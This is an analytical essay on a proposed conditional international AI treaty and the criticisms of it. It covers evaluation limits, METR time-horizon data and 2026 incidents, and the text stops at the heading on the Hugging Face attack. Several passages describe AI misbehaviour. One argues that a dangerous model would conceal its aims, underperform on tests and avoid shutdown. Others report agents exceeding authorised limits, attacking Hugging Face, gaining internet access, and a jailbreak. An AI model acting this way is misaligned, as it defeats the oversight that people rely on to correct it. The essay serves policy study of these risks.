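# Criticisms of conditional AI treaties from pause advocates and from opponents of regulation

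## What a conditional AI treaty proposes and who objects to it

A conditional AI treaty is an international agreement under which states let development of the most advanced AI systems (frontier AI) continue, but commit in advance to halt it if a designated body finds that the risk has become too high. Its proponents are mainly concerned about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. No such treaty exists. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate, proposed the idea. The proposal falls between two better-known positions, that governments should stop frontier AI development immediately and that they should not stop it at all, and people on both sides have reasons to dislike it.

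The trigger is the finding that activates the duty to halt, and the deciding body is whoever makes that finding. Until the finding is made, the duty is a dormant obligation, meaning that states have legally agreed to it but don't yet have to do anything.

### From an immediate pause to a conditional one

The Existential Risk Observatory itself first supported a pause. In *AI Policy Proposals* (2023), published that November, it asked governments to cap training runs at roughly the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from earlier that year. It put that level at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. The Observatory argued that nobody should train a model more capable than GPT-4, because a catastrophe could happen during training as well as after release, and nobody had a method for ruling one out. It admitted in the same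 document that it was unclear how to keep a pause in place beyond a few years.

The position had changed a year later, when Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME on 15 November 2024. He noted that activist groups such as PauseAI had already asked for a treaty to pause development globally, but that many people did not find this "politically palatable". The missing pieces of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-like cognition) might take a long time to arrive, he wrote, and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. He cited Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, who had compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. But Barten also argued against delaying the legal work. Another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might leave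 AGI only a few months of training away, and a treaty takes longer than that to negotiate.

The change was not purely tactical, since Barten also had doubts about an immediate pause. In the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he called the pause position intellectually defensible and expressed support for PauseAI's work. But he said he would hesitate to pause AI even if he personally had the power to do so, because the systems of May 2025 had probably not yet reached the dangerous level and the economic reasons to continue were large. Pause advocates dispute his judgement that a halt at that point would probably have come too early.

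### The provisions

The article contained only a sketch. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals others had made since 2023 and then recommended provisions of its own, each in a paragraph or less, but did not draft treaty text.

The first provision is a compute threshold, which limits the treaty's rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The treaty uses compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because computing power is easier to monitor than most things about AI. Crossing the threshold would bring scrutiny but would not by itself halt development. Scholefield and colleagues set no figure, leaving AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, to choose the number, revise it and add other measures if compute alone proves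 too crude. Among the proposals they reviewed, one treaty draft would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP and PauseAI's at 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference, so it is unclear how many developers the treaty would cover. Several of those other proposals would also let an international laboratory work above the limit set for private companies, an exemption that the Observatory's version does not include.

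Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to audits during development. Safety institutes or other public bodies would run evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) at intervals the institutes approve. These bodies would have at least partial access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could separately audit the developer's information security, risk-management procedures and safety culture.

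The TIME article gave safety institutes the job of deciding whether the treaty's trigger had been met, because they already know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories. In the article, the trigger was AI coming too close to loss of control. The later paper broadened it to a model posing an "unacceptable risk", which also covers other malfunctions and malicious use, such as help with biological weapons. A model could therefore meet the trigger while remaining entirely under human control.

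The deciding body would be a network of institutes, and Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for what happens when its members disagree. They note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to recognise each other's results. American and Chinese institutes could then each end up judging their own country's models, with each side relying on the other's findings.

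The institutes also differ greatly in their resources. Barten's article listed China among the countries that had set one up, but according to the paper, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five institutions that together perform similar functions. Little had changed by October 2026, when Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, found no specialised, centralised Chinese counterpart to the main American testing agency. The American agency, since renamed, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, while British developers released one.

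If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, each state party would have to ensure that the model's development stops. An international inspectorate might carry out inspections, which could reduce suspicion between states, but national governments would still be responsible for enforcement.

To make evasion harder, companies that rent out computing power would have to verify their customers' identities and report, as best they can, how much computation each customer uses. States would also watch the AI chip supply chain through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres and on-site inspections. They might also use tracking hardware in the chips if further research shows that it works.

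The last provision concerns participation, which must include at least the United States and China for the treaty to be effective. Ideally, the treaty would cover both military and civilian models, whether governments or companies build them. The Existential Risk Observatory said in its announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, that it had left mass unemployment, extreme inequality and the gradual disempowerment of humans out of scope.

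Barten's main argument for the treaty is that people who disagree about the danger can all sign it. He argues in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* that someone who thinks AI will never become capable enough to trigger the halt has no rational reason to refuse. This seems right about the halt but less right about the audits and reporting duties, which start as soon as the treaty does. A sceptic would bear their cost even if the danger never came, and would also have to trust the institutes not to find a danger that isn't there.

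### Where the idea comes from

Barten presented the treaty as an extension of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines these as promises that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Capability X acts as a tripwire. In the standard example, it is the ability to guide a malicious novice through producing a chemical or biological weapon, and the safeguards are protection against theft of the model and reliable refusal of such requests. The framework appeals to people who disagree about timelines for much the same reason that Barten gives. Those who expect the capability soon also expect real safeguards soon, while those who expect it late, or not at all, expect to pay for little beyond testing.

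Barten cites Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) for the idea, but their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, gives it a more limited role. The paper recommends that major AI companies make if-then commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete". It recommends that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows, and that they be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. The conditional treaty looks more like an international version of the recommendations for governments than like the company commitments it is named after.

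An argument about companies' if-then commitments may not apply to the treaty, because the two work differently. A company's commitment names a capability and prescribes a safeguard, with a pause as the fallback, while the treaty relies on an overall judgement of risk and prescribes the pause itself. A company can also rewrite its own policy, whereas a state that leaves a treaty has to do so in front of the other parties. Companies also set their own thresholds. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies now have capability thresholds of some kind, with no common benchmark among them. A treaty would at least put one network of institutes in charge of the standard.

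### What "conditional" means, and who has to prove what

The treaty is called "conditional" because its halt depends on a finding that a system has become too dangerous. Recent writing about the United States and China often discusses a different condition, where one state holds back only if its rival does. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. A pause could depend on the rival without any finding of risk, as when two governments agree to stop together next month. The Observatory's treaty has both conditions,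 since the halt waits for a finding and the arrangement requires the two leading powers to take part. The objection that the finding would come too late therefore applies only to halts that wait for one, whereas nearly any international halt is open to the objection that rivals would cheat.

Rules also differ in what they allow while nobody knows whether a system is safe. Some permit development until somebody finds danger, while others forbid it until the developer has shown that the system is safe. Developers typically show this through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system's risk stays below a set limit. If an institute audits a model halfway through training and the results are ambiguous, training continues under the permissive rule and stops under the strict one.

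The conditional treaty can be read as setting either a permissive or a strict rule. Existential Risk Observatory summarises the proposal as pausing AI when the institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable, which is the permissive rule. But Scholefield and colleagues also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and that they may demand safety cases, which leans towards the strict rule. An ambiguous audit would not trigger a pause under the first wording, but it might under the second. Bengio and colleagues were clearer, at least about the most powerful future systems. They thought it wrong to treat these as safe until proven unsafe, and they put the burden of proof on developers. Much of the criticism from either side depends on which version the critic has in mind. Critics can object that the permissive version will let dangerous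 systems through, or that no developer could ever satisfy the strict one.

### The two camps

Pause advocates agree that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping, but they disagree about what to stop. PauseAI, an activist group, wants a treaty that halts frontier development now, without waiting for a further finding of danger. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*), wants a narrower prohibition. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), its director Andrea Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. He would ban its development worldwide but allow other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness, and he thinks that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.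 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, goes further on enforcement. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would ban large-scale training and restrict some research.

These groups differ in how closely they agree with the Observatory. In 2024, Barten named Miotti as someone thinking in a similar direction, and a ban on superintelligence alone would, like the conditional treaty, leave much of today's AI unaffected. But Barten said that members of PauseAI and another group, StopAI, do not share his approach. Some politicians combine these groups' positions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes US Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development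 and ban superintelligence.

Opponents of regulation have even less in common. Libertarian critics object to the power that a treaty would give to states and their agencies, and would probably dislike the reporting duties even if no halt ever came. Pro-innovation critics worry more about losing or delaying benefits in fields such as medicine and science, and many of them think the extinction risk is remote or speculative. Others care mainly about national competition and think their country must keep its lead whatever the risk. These last two groups may be comfortable with an active state. Someone who supports export controls on chips to hold back China does not object in principle to government control of computing power, only to controls that would also bind their own side.

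The current US administration draws on several of these objections. In November 2026, VOA reported, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but also that "we have to watch it". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes him as saying of relations with China that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure includes the enforcement or verification that the conditional treaty would need.

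### What the critics object to

Direct criticism of this treaty is sparse. Barten presented the TIME article, then the paper, then a later piece on US–China trade talks on LessWrong, a forum for people concerned about AI risk, where he posts as otto.barten. The three posts drew eight, two and zero comments respectively. He has reported wide support for the idea among people who work on existential risk, with disagreement mostly about details such as whether a network or a single global organisation should decide. However, he is a proponent describing how his own work was received, and the short comment threads suggest inattention at least as much as agreement.

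Most of the relevant arguments were first made against companies' safety policies, licensing schemes, or a ban on superintelligence, and not all of them apply fully to a conditional treaty. For example, the post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI ever showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done so, or nearly done so, and that companies should therefore pause. This is some evidence of what companies do when nothing binds them, but it counts against a treaty only if governments with a legal duty to act would ignore the same warnings.

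The table lists the main objections, the camp that presses each one hardest, and the kind of proposal critics first made it against.

| Objection | Mainly from | First aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Tests will not reveal the danger early enough for a halt to help | Pause advocates | Company safety policies |
| Clear warnings will come and nobody will stop | Pause advocates | Company if-then commitments |
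| A promise to stop later makes racing respectable now | Pause advocates | Company safety policies |
| Special interests could capture the deciding body | Opponents of regulation | Licensing of AI developers |
| The deciding body would halt systems that are safe | Opponents of regulation | Licensing and prior approval |
| The treaty is a permanent ban under another name | Opponents of regulation | Pauses and superintelligence bans |
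| Rival states would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat | National-competition critics | Any international halt |

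## Whether the danger can be detected in time

A treaty that requires a halt only after a finding of danger is useful only if the finding comes while a halt can still prevent the harm. Pause advocates doubt that it will. Their argument against companies' safety policies applies almost unchanged to the treaty, because the institutes would depend on the same kinds of tests that companies use. The treaty would also be slower to trigger a halt, because several institutes and at least two governments must act first, whereas a company that sees an alarming result can stop its own training run the same day.

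For the treaty to work, three things must be true:

1. A measurable sign appears before AI becomes dangerous.
2. The tests pick up the sign.
3. Enough time then remains to halt development.

Proponents need all of these to hold, and critics need only one to fail.

### Whether a sign comes first

The main reason to expect a warning sign is that AI has mostly improved gradually. Scholefield and colleagues repeat the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s list of abilities that could lead to loss of control, which includes scheming against overseers, spreading to other computers without help, offensive hacking and doing AI research. All of these come in weaker and stronger forms, and the weaker ones should appear in earlier models.

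But the gradual improvement that researchers have observed is not guaranteed to continue. The sudden breakthrough that Barten described in TIME would be an exception, and it is a problem for the treaty as well as a reason to prepare one early. The best model before the breakthrough could fall short of the trigger, and the first model after it could already be beyond control. The law would then be in place, but regulators would have no sign to act on except whatever auditors could catch during that model's few months of training.

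Smaller surprises have already happened. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for oversight because auditors can't read unwritten reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes, so an ability they expected around 2030 had arrived in 2026. Although their forecast was wrong, their test did detect the jump once they had the model. But Astra nearly exhausted their set of tasks, so another jump of the same size would be hard to measure with it.

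Some pause advocates go further and argue that the warning sign would be missing in the systems that matter most, because a dangerous system would have a reason to hide it. A system might have aims that its developers would correct if they knew about them. If it understood its own situation, it would know that revealing those aims, or the abilities it would use to pursue them, leads to retraining or shutdown. It would then do better to behave well, and perhaps to underperform on tests, until nobody could stop it.

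Each step of this can fail. The system may have no lasting aims, or may have them and be bad at concealing them. Concealment is a skill, so systems that do it badly should appear before systems that do it well. Waiting is also risky for the system, because the developer may retrain it or build a more capable one with different aims. It might therefore act early despite a poor chance of success, and a failed attempt would be a clear warning.

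So the argument doesn't establish that there will be no warning. But I think a more modest version is harder to answer, namely that a plan for surviving AI should still work if no warning comes, just as a security engineer plans for an attacker who makes no mistakes. The conditional treaty can't meet that standard because it is designed to impose a halt only after a warning.

### Whether the tests pick it up

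Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science. They quote the UK AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that would have to judge whether a model meets the trigger, as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". This means the institute can't confidently assure others that a particular system is safe. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change a model's score a great deal. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

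Testers also have to know what to look for. Much current work concerns dangers that people can already describe, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Tests for specific abilities are little use against dangers nobody has thought of. Some pause advocates compare facing those dangers to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you can be confident of losing without being able to say how.

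Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers outright, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. That would reduce disputes about what a result means, but such a trial takes far longer than a set of exam questions, which shortens whatever warning there is. His reassurance about failed tests also assumes that the model performed as well as it could.

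The TIME article suggested that developers could keep building general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. It took that level from nuclear reactors. No current evaluation comes close to measuring such a small probability for an AI system.

#### What METR measures

The best-known measure of general AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of finishing a task that would take a human expert two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the expert.

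In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The estimated horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and a little over five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

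METR attaches many caveats to these numbers. Changing the set of tasks moved the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and had estimated the others. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, and found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One METR researcher wrote on Twitter that the organisation means it when it calls a measurement extremely noisy.

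The intervals are widest for the best models because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and these models were running out of tasks to fail. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks took longer than 30 hours. If the institutes had set a trigger at 16 hours and the danger had been at 128 hours, eight times higher, they would have had no reliable measurements between the two.

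METR has since worked on this, and in November 2026 it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

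Task length does not measure risk. METR's original tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. A model that is unusually good at deceiving people might also have a shorter horizon than one that is harmless under good controls. An institute could use the horizon as one factor in its judgement, but a fixed number of hours would be the wrong trigger for a treaty.

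### Whether enough time remains

With those reservations, a growth rate does allow a rough check on the timing. Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate. The warning time, from the moment a model meets the trigger to the moment a halt would no longer help, is then:

**warning time = doubling time × log2(capability at the danger point / capability at the trigger)**

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two levels. The response time is how long it takes to detect that a model has met the trigger, decide on a halt and enforce it. The treaty works only if:

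**warning time > response time**

If the danger point is eight times the trigger, three doublings separate them. If the institutes need three months to detect that a model has met the trigger, they and their governments need two months to decide, and enforcement takes three more, the total response time is eight months. The table applies these assumptions to three growth rates. It also shows how large the gap between the trigger and the danger point would have to be for enforcement to take effect just as the danger point is reached.

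| Doubling time | Warning time with an eightfold gap | Margin over an 8-month response | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 4 months to spare | 4-fold |
| 89 days | About 9 months | Less than 1 month to spare | About 7-fold |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 months too short | 16-fold |

With these numbers, the treaty works only if the doubling time is longer than about 81 days. A doubling time of four months leaves some room for delay. At METR's fastest estimate, 89 days, the treaty works only if almost nothing goes wrong. At two months, the halt would come two months too late to help.

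Every input here is an assumption. Nobody knows where the danger point is, so nobody knows how large the gap is. The eight months are a guess at how a network that doesn't exist would perform. Detection could take the full three months. METR says that a standard time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, but an institute that tests at intervals will usually find out some time after the model has met the trigger, and a deeper investigation takes longer. METR's examination of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research took about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

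Measurement error shortens the warning. If a test shows half of a model's true capability, which is within the factor of two that METR reports for its own figures, the institutes notice the danger one doubling late. With a four-month doubling time, that leaves eight months of warning, exactly the response time. With an 89-day doubling time, it leaves about six months, which is too short, and the treaty fails. The effect is the same if the tests are accurate but the danger point is half as high as assumed.

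Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the gap between trigger and danger contained a similar range where difficulty barely rises, a model could cross it much faster than the formula implies.

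#### If progress speeds up

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, and AI may be shortening it. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the three doublings would take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months instead of 12, and the treaty would fail.

The best evidence on this is METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this figure is also very uncertain. If growth in task length had sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would now be two months, which is the case where the treaty fails.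 The warning time would be about nine months at the bottom of METR's range and four months at the top.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores rather than task length, and it warned that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take more on trust than METR would like.

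Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If loss of control requires the competence at messy tasks that real research needs, the relevant doubling time may be considerably longer than four months, which would give the treaty more time. But Naam relies mostly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, hasn't published comparable detail.

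### Models that outsiders have not seen

The tests also have to happen before companies start using a model internally. METR's regular tracker covers only public models, and not all of those. Companies often use a new model themselves before releasing it, and it could then speed up AI research or gain access to the systems that are supposed to contain it, so an outside test at release could come after the danger had begun.

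Keeping models unreleased has already limited what outsiders could see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one step up. He thinks that argument no longer works once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's corresponding figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that were not yet public.

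METR saw those models because Anthropic invited it. A treaty would replace the invitation with a right of access, which would be an improvement. But American and Chinese institutes might still have to rely on each other's findings, and any argument over an edited version of the evidence would use up some of the warning time.

### How far the treaty's design can answer this

The treaty already contains several partial replies, and its authors could strengthen some of them.

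Setting the trigger well below the danger point gives more warning. Each extra doubling in the gap adds one doubling time, so with a doubling time of two months, widening the gap from eightfold to 32-fold would raise the warning from six months to ten. Tests may also work better at a lower trigger, because they are more reliable in the range that models have already reached, and weaker systems are probably worse at hiding things. But a low trigger doesn't help with a jump larger than the gap, and it causes more false alarms. Pause advocates can also ask how low is low enough. If nobody knows where the danger point is, today's models may already meet a trigger set comfortably below it, and the conditional treaty would then require the same thing as an immediate pause.

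The treaty's audits during training are the best answer to internal use, and they also help with sudden jumps. If a breakthrough produced AGI in a few months of training, monthly tests would give auditors several chances to notice before the run ended. Cutting detection from three months to one would also shorten the total response to six months. In the two-month case that only equals the warning time, so the institutes would have to decide faster too. A rule that suspended training while they deliberated would help more than better tests would, but neither that rule nor more frequent testing would make the tests more accurate.

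The compute threshold could also let the institutes prepare before a large training run starts, because the developer already knows roughly how much computation it will use. This helps with detection, but compute is only an "initial filter", and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Some researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues would revise the threshold every couple of months for that reason. There is also disagreement about whether to count the computation used to improve a model after its main training. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a compute threshold might miss similar progress. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to chips. The hardest case for this filter would be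 a breakthrough that made small training runs powerful, which is close to the case Barten worries about.

Another reply is to read the treaty as setting the strict rule, which puts the burden of proof on developers. The treaty would then depend less on tests detecting signs of danger. But nobody can yet make the case for safety very well. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, accept that developers can't currently explain how their systems reach conclusions. Applied strictly, the rule might halt frontier development as soon as the treaty took effect.

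Barten's case for agreeing the treaty early also applies here, since negotiations that began only after a warning would delay the response. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He thinks the case for having the option is strong, but he is less sure how it would work between countries. This is a good argument for agreeing the duty in advance, but it doesn't show that a conditional duty is better than an immediate one, because an immediate pause would take just as long to negotiate and would then need no warning.

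The most direct reply to the claim that the first warning will also be the last is that there have already been many minor warnings, including incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. The systems involved were capable enough to cause trouble but not capable enough to avoid getting caught, as one would expect if abilities develop gradually. A more capable successor might be harder to catch. METR may have found another warning in its work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, outsiders with enough access took 11 weeks to detect a sign of the kind the treaty relies on.

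## Whether warnings lead to a halt

If the institutes found that a model had become too dangerous, governments would still have to accept the finding, order a halt and keep it in place while companies and investors complained about the cost. Many pause advocates expect governments to fail at this even if the tests work. They think clear warnings will come and be widely discussed, but development will continue.

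Pause advocates make the same argument against people who say they would support a pause later, but not yet. A treaty has an advantage here because states would agree in advance what a finding obliges them to do, instead of debating it during an emergency, but they would still have to comply. No state has faced such a duty, so the best available evidence is how governments and companies responded to the warnings of 2026.

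### The case for pausing before the warning comes

People who want to pause later give several reasons. Today's models may not be dangerous yet. Safety researchers would have more capable AI to work with during a later pause. There may be only enough support to pause for a few months in total, in which case pausing early would waste it. And if a pause came and no danger appeared, the public might turn against AI safety measures in general.

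Advocates of an early pause doubt all of this. Their most practical objection is that AI development can't stop as soon as someone decides it should. Officials have to write rules, work out how to track chips and negotiate with other countries, and models keep improving while they do. Anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment therefore has to decide well before it, without knowing when it is. Every month that politicians spend arguing adds to the response time in the warning-time condition.

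Some current models already seem dangerous to some degree, and nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. If governments wait until everyone agrees that the danger is real, they will have to start building the means to halt AI development at a bad time. The treaty partly addresses this problem, because negotiators would build those means in advance and an institute could find a risk unacceptable without being certain of harm. But governments about to lose a lot of money would probably ask for more certainty than the treaty required.

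Advocates of an early pause also think one pause would make later ones easier. Many people withhold support because they believe a pause is impossible, and a first pause would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind trained inspectors, working reporting systems and a list of what went badly. Advocates argue that governments should have this experience before they need to stop AI in earnest, since doing so may one day be the most important thing a government does.

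A conditional treaty's obligation to halt is a problem because nobody uses it until the day it matters. Audits and chip reporting would be running by then, but no one would have tried to stop large training runs in two rival countries at once. The parties could reduce the problem by rehearsing, for example with a scheduled one-week halt each year. A rehearsal would test the inspectors and the communication between capitals, but not whether a government would accept a halt with no end date.

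The idea that support for pausing is limited makes most sense for a country or company that pauses alone. It can stop for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind its rivals, so pausing for a month now leaves one less month for a later pause. If all the leading countries stop together, no rival catches up in the meantime and the limit mostly disappears.

### Whether an early pause would make a later one harder

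The strongest reply to the argument from practice is that a pause people come to regret could make the next one less likely. If the United States paused alone while the immediate risk was low, and China caught up, the companies that had lost money would say the pause had done little for safety, and they would probably be right. Someone can favour a pause and still think an early one is as likely to hurt the chances of a later one as to help them.

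Covid is the usual example. Before 2020, most people probably accepted, in the abstract, that a pandemic could justify emergency measures. Then governments imposed them, many people came to judge them harshly, and opponents had years to organise. Scientists learned a great deal, but the public may have become less willing to accept the measures again.

Pause advocates reply that the comparison is unfair. Lockdowns changed daily life for almost everyone, whereas a halt to frontier training would leave existing products running and most people would hardly notice it. They also point out that the pandemic produced a proven way to develop and manufacture vaccines quickly. A second AI pause would concern more capable systems than the first, so people might judge it afresh, as they would the response to a much deadlier virus.

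Both sides are relying on impressions rather than data. The important question is probably whether people think afterwards that the measure was fair and that it worked. An early pause would struggle to show that it worked, because if it succeeds, nothing happens. A halt under the treaty would at least come with a finding that governments could publish. But if that finding later proved to be a false alarm, the treaty would have the same problem as an early pause, and people would trust the institutes' next finding less.

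People also disagree about how long a halt would take. A government that had decided to act could tell its few large AI companies to stop before settling the details, which might achieve most of the effect within days. A lasting arrangement with China would take longer, since each side would need to trust the other's evidence and agree on how to check compliance. Events in June 2026 partly tested whether a government could stop its own companies that quickly.

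### What followed the warnings of 2026

The table lists the year's main warnings and what happened next. The last row is there for contrast, since no particular incident prompted it.

| Warning | Date (2026) | Who acted | How fast | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reported way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 | 12 June | US government, then Anthropic | Order within days of the model's release; Anthropic complied the same day | Use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
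| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July | OpenAI | About seven weeks after the first signs, but the same day as the alert of 19 July | Some test runs at once, then some training for two weeks and one large run until 28 August |
| OpenAI's Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability, which OpenAI later confirms | 7 August and 1 September | OpenAI | One day after the first assessment | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules; the release went ahead on 3 September |
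| An OpenAI research model gains internet access | September | OpenAI | Almost immediately | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Late September | OpenAI | Before the planned release | Release of that version; the next came out on 17 November |
| No specific incident | 30 November | Anthropic | Not applicable | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks |

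#### A government order in June

Using powers it already had, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Fable 5 had come out earlier the same week, so the order led to the withdrawal of a leading product within days of its release.

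This is good evidence against the view that governments are always too slow, but weaker evidence that they act quickly on the right warnings. The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), not loss of control. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that the technique it had seen turned up only a few minor security flaws that other public models could also find. LBC also reported that the government had earlier put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An outsider can't easily tell how much the technical evidence mattered.

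The order was also about who could use the models, and Anthropic remained free to develop new ones. By November, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) was comparing OpenAI's latest release with Claude Fable 5.2. Some pause advocates think a halt on public use alone is worse than none, because the company can keep improving its models internally while outsiders can no longer examine them.

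Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. But it warned that governments would halt nearly all new releases if they treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

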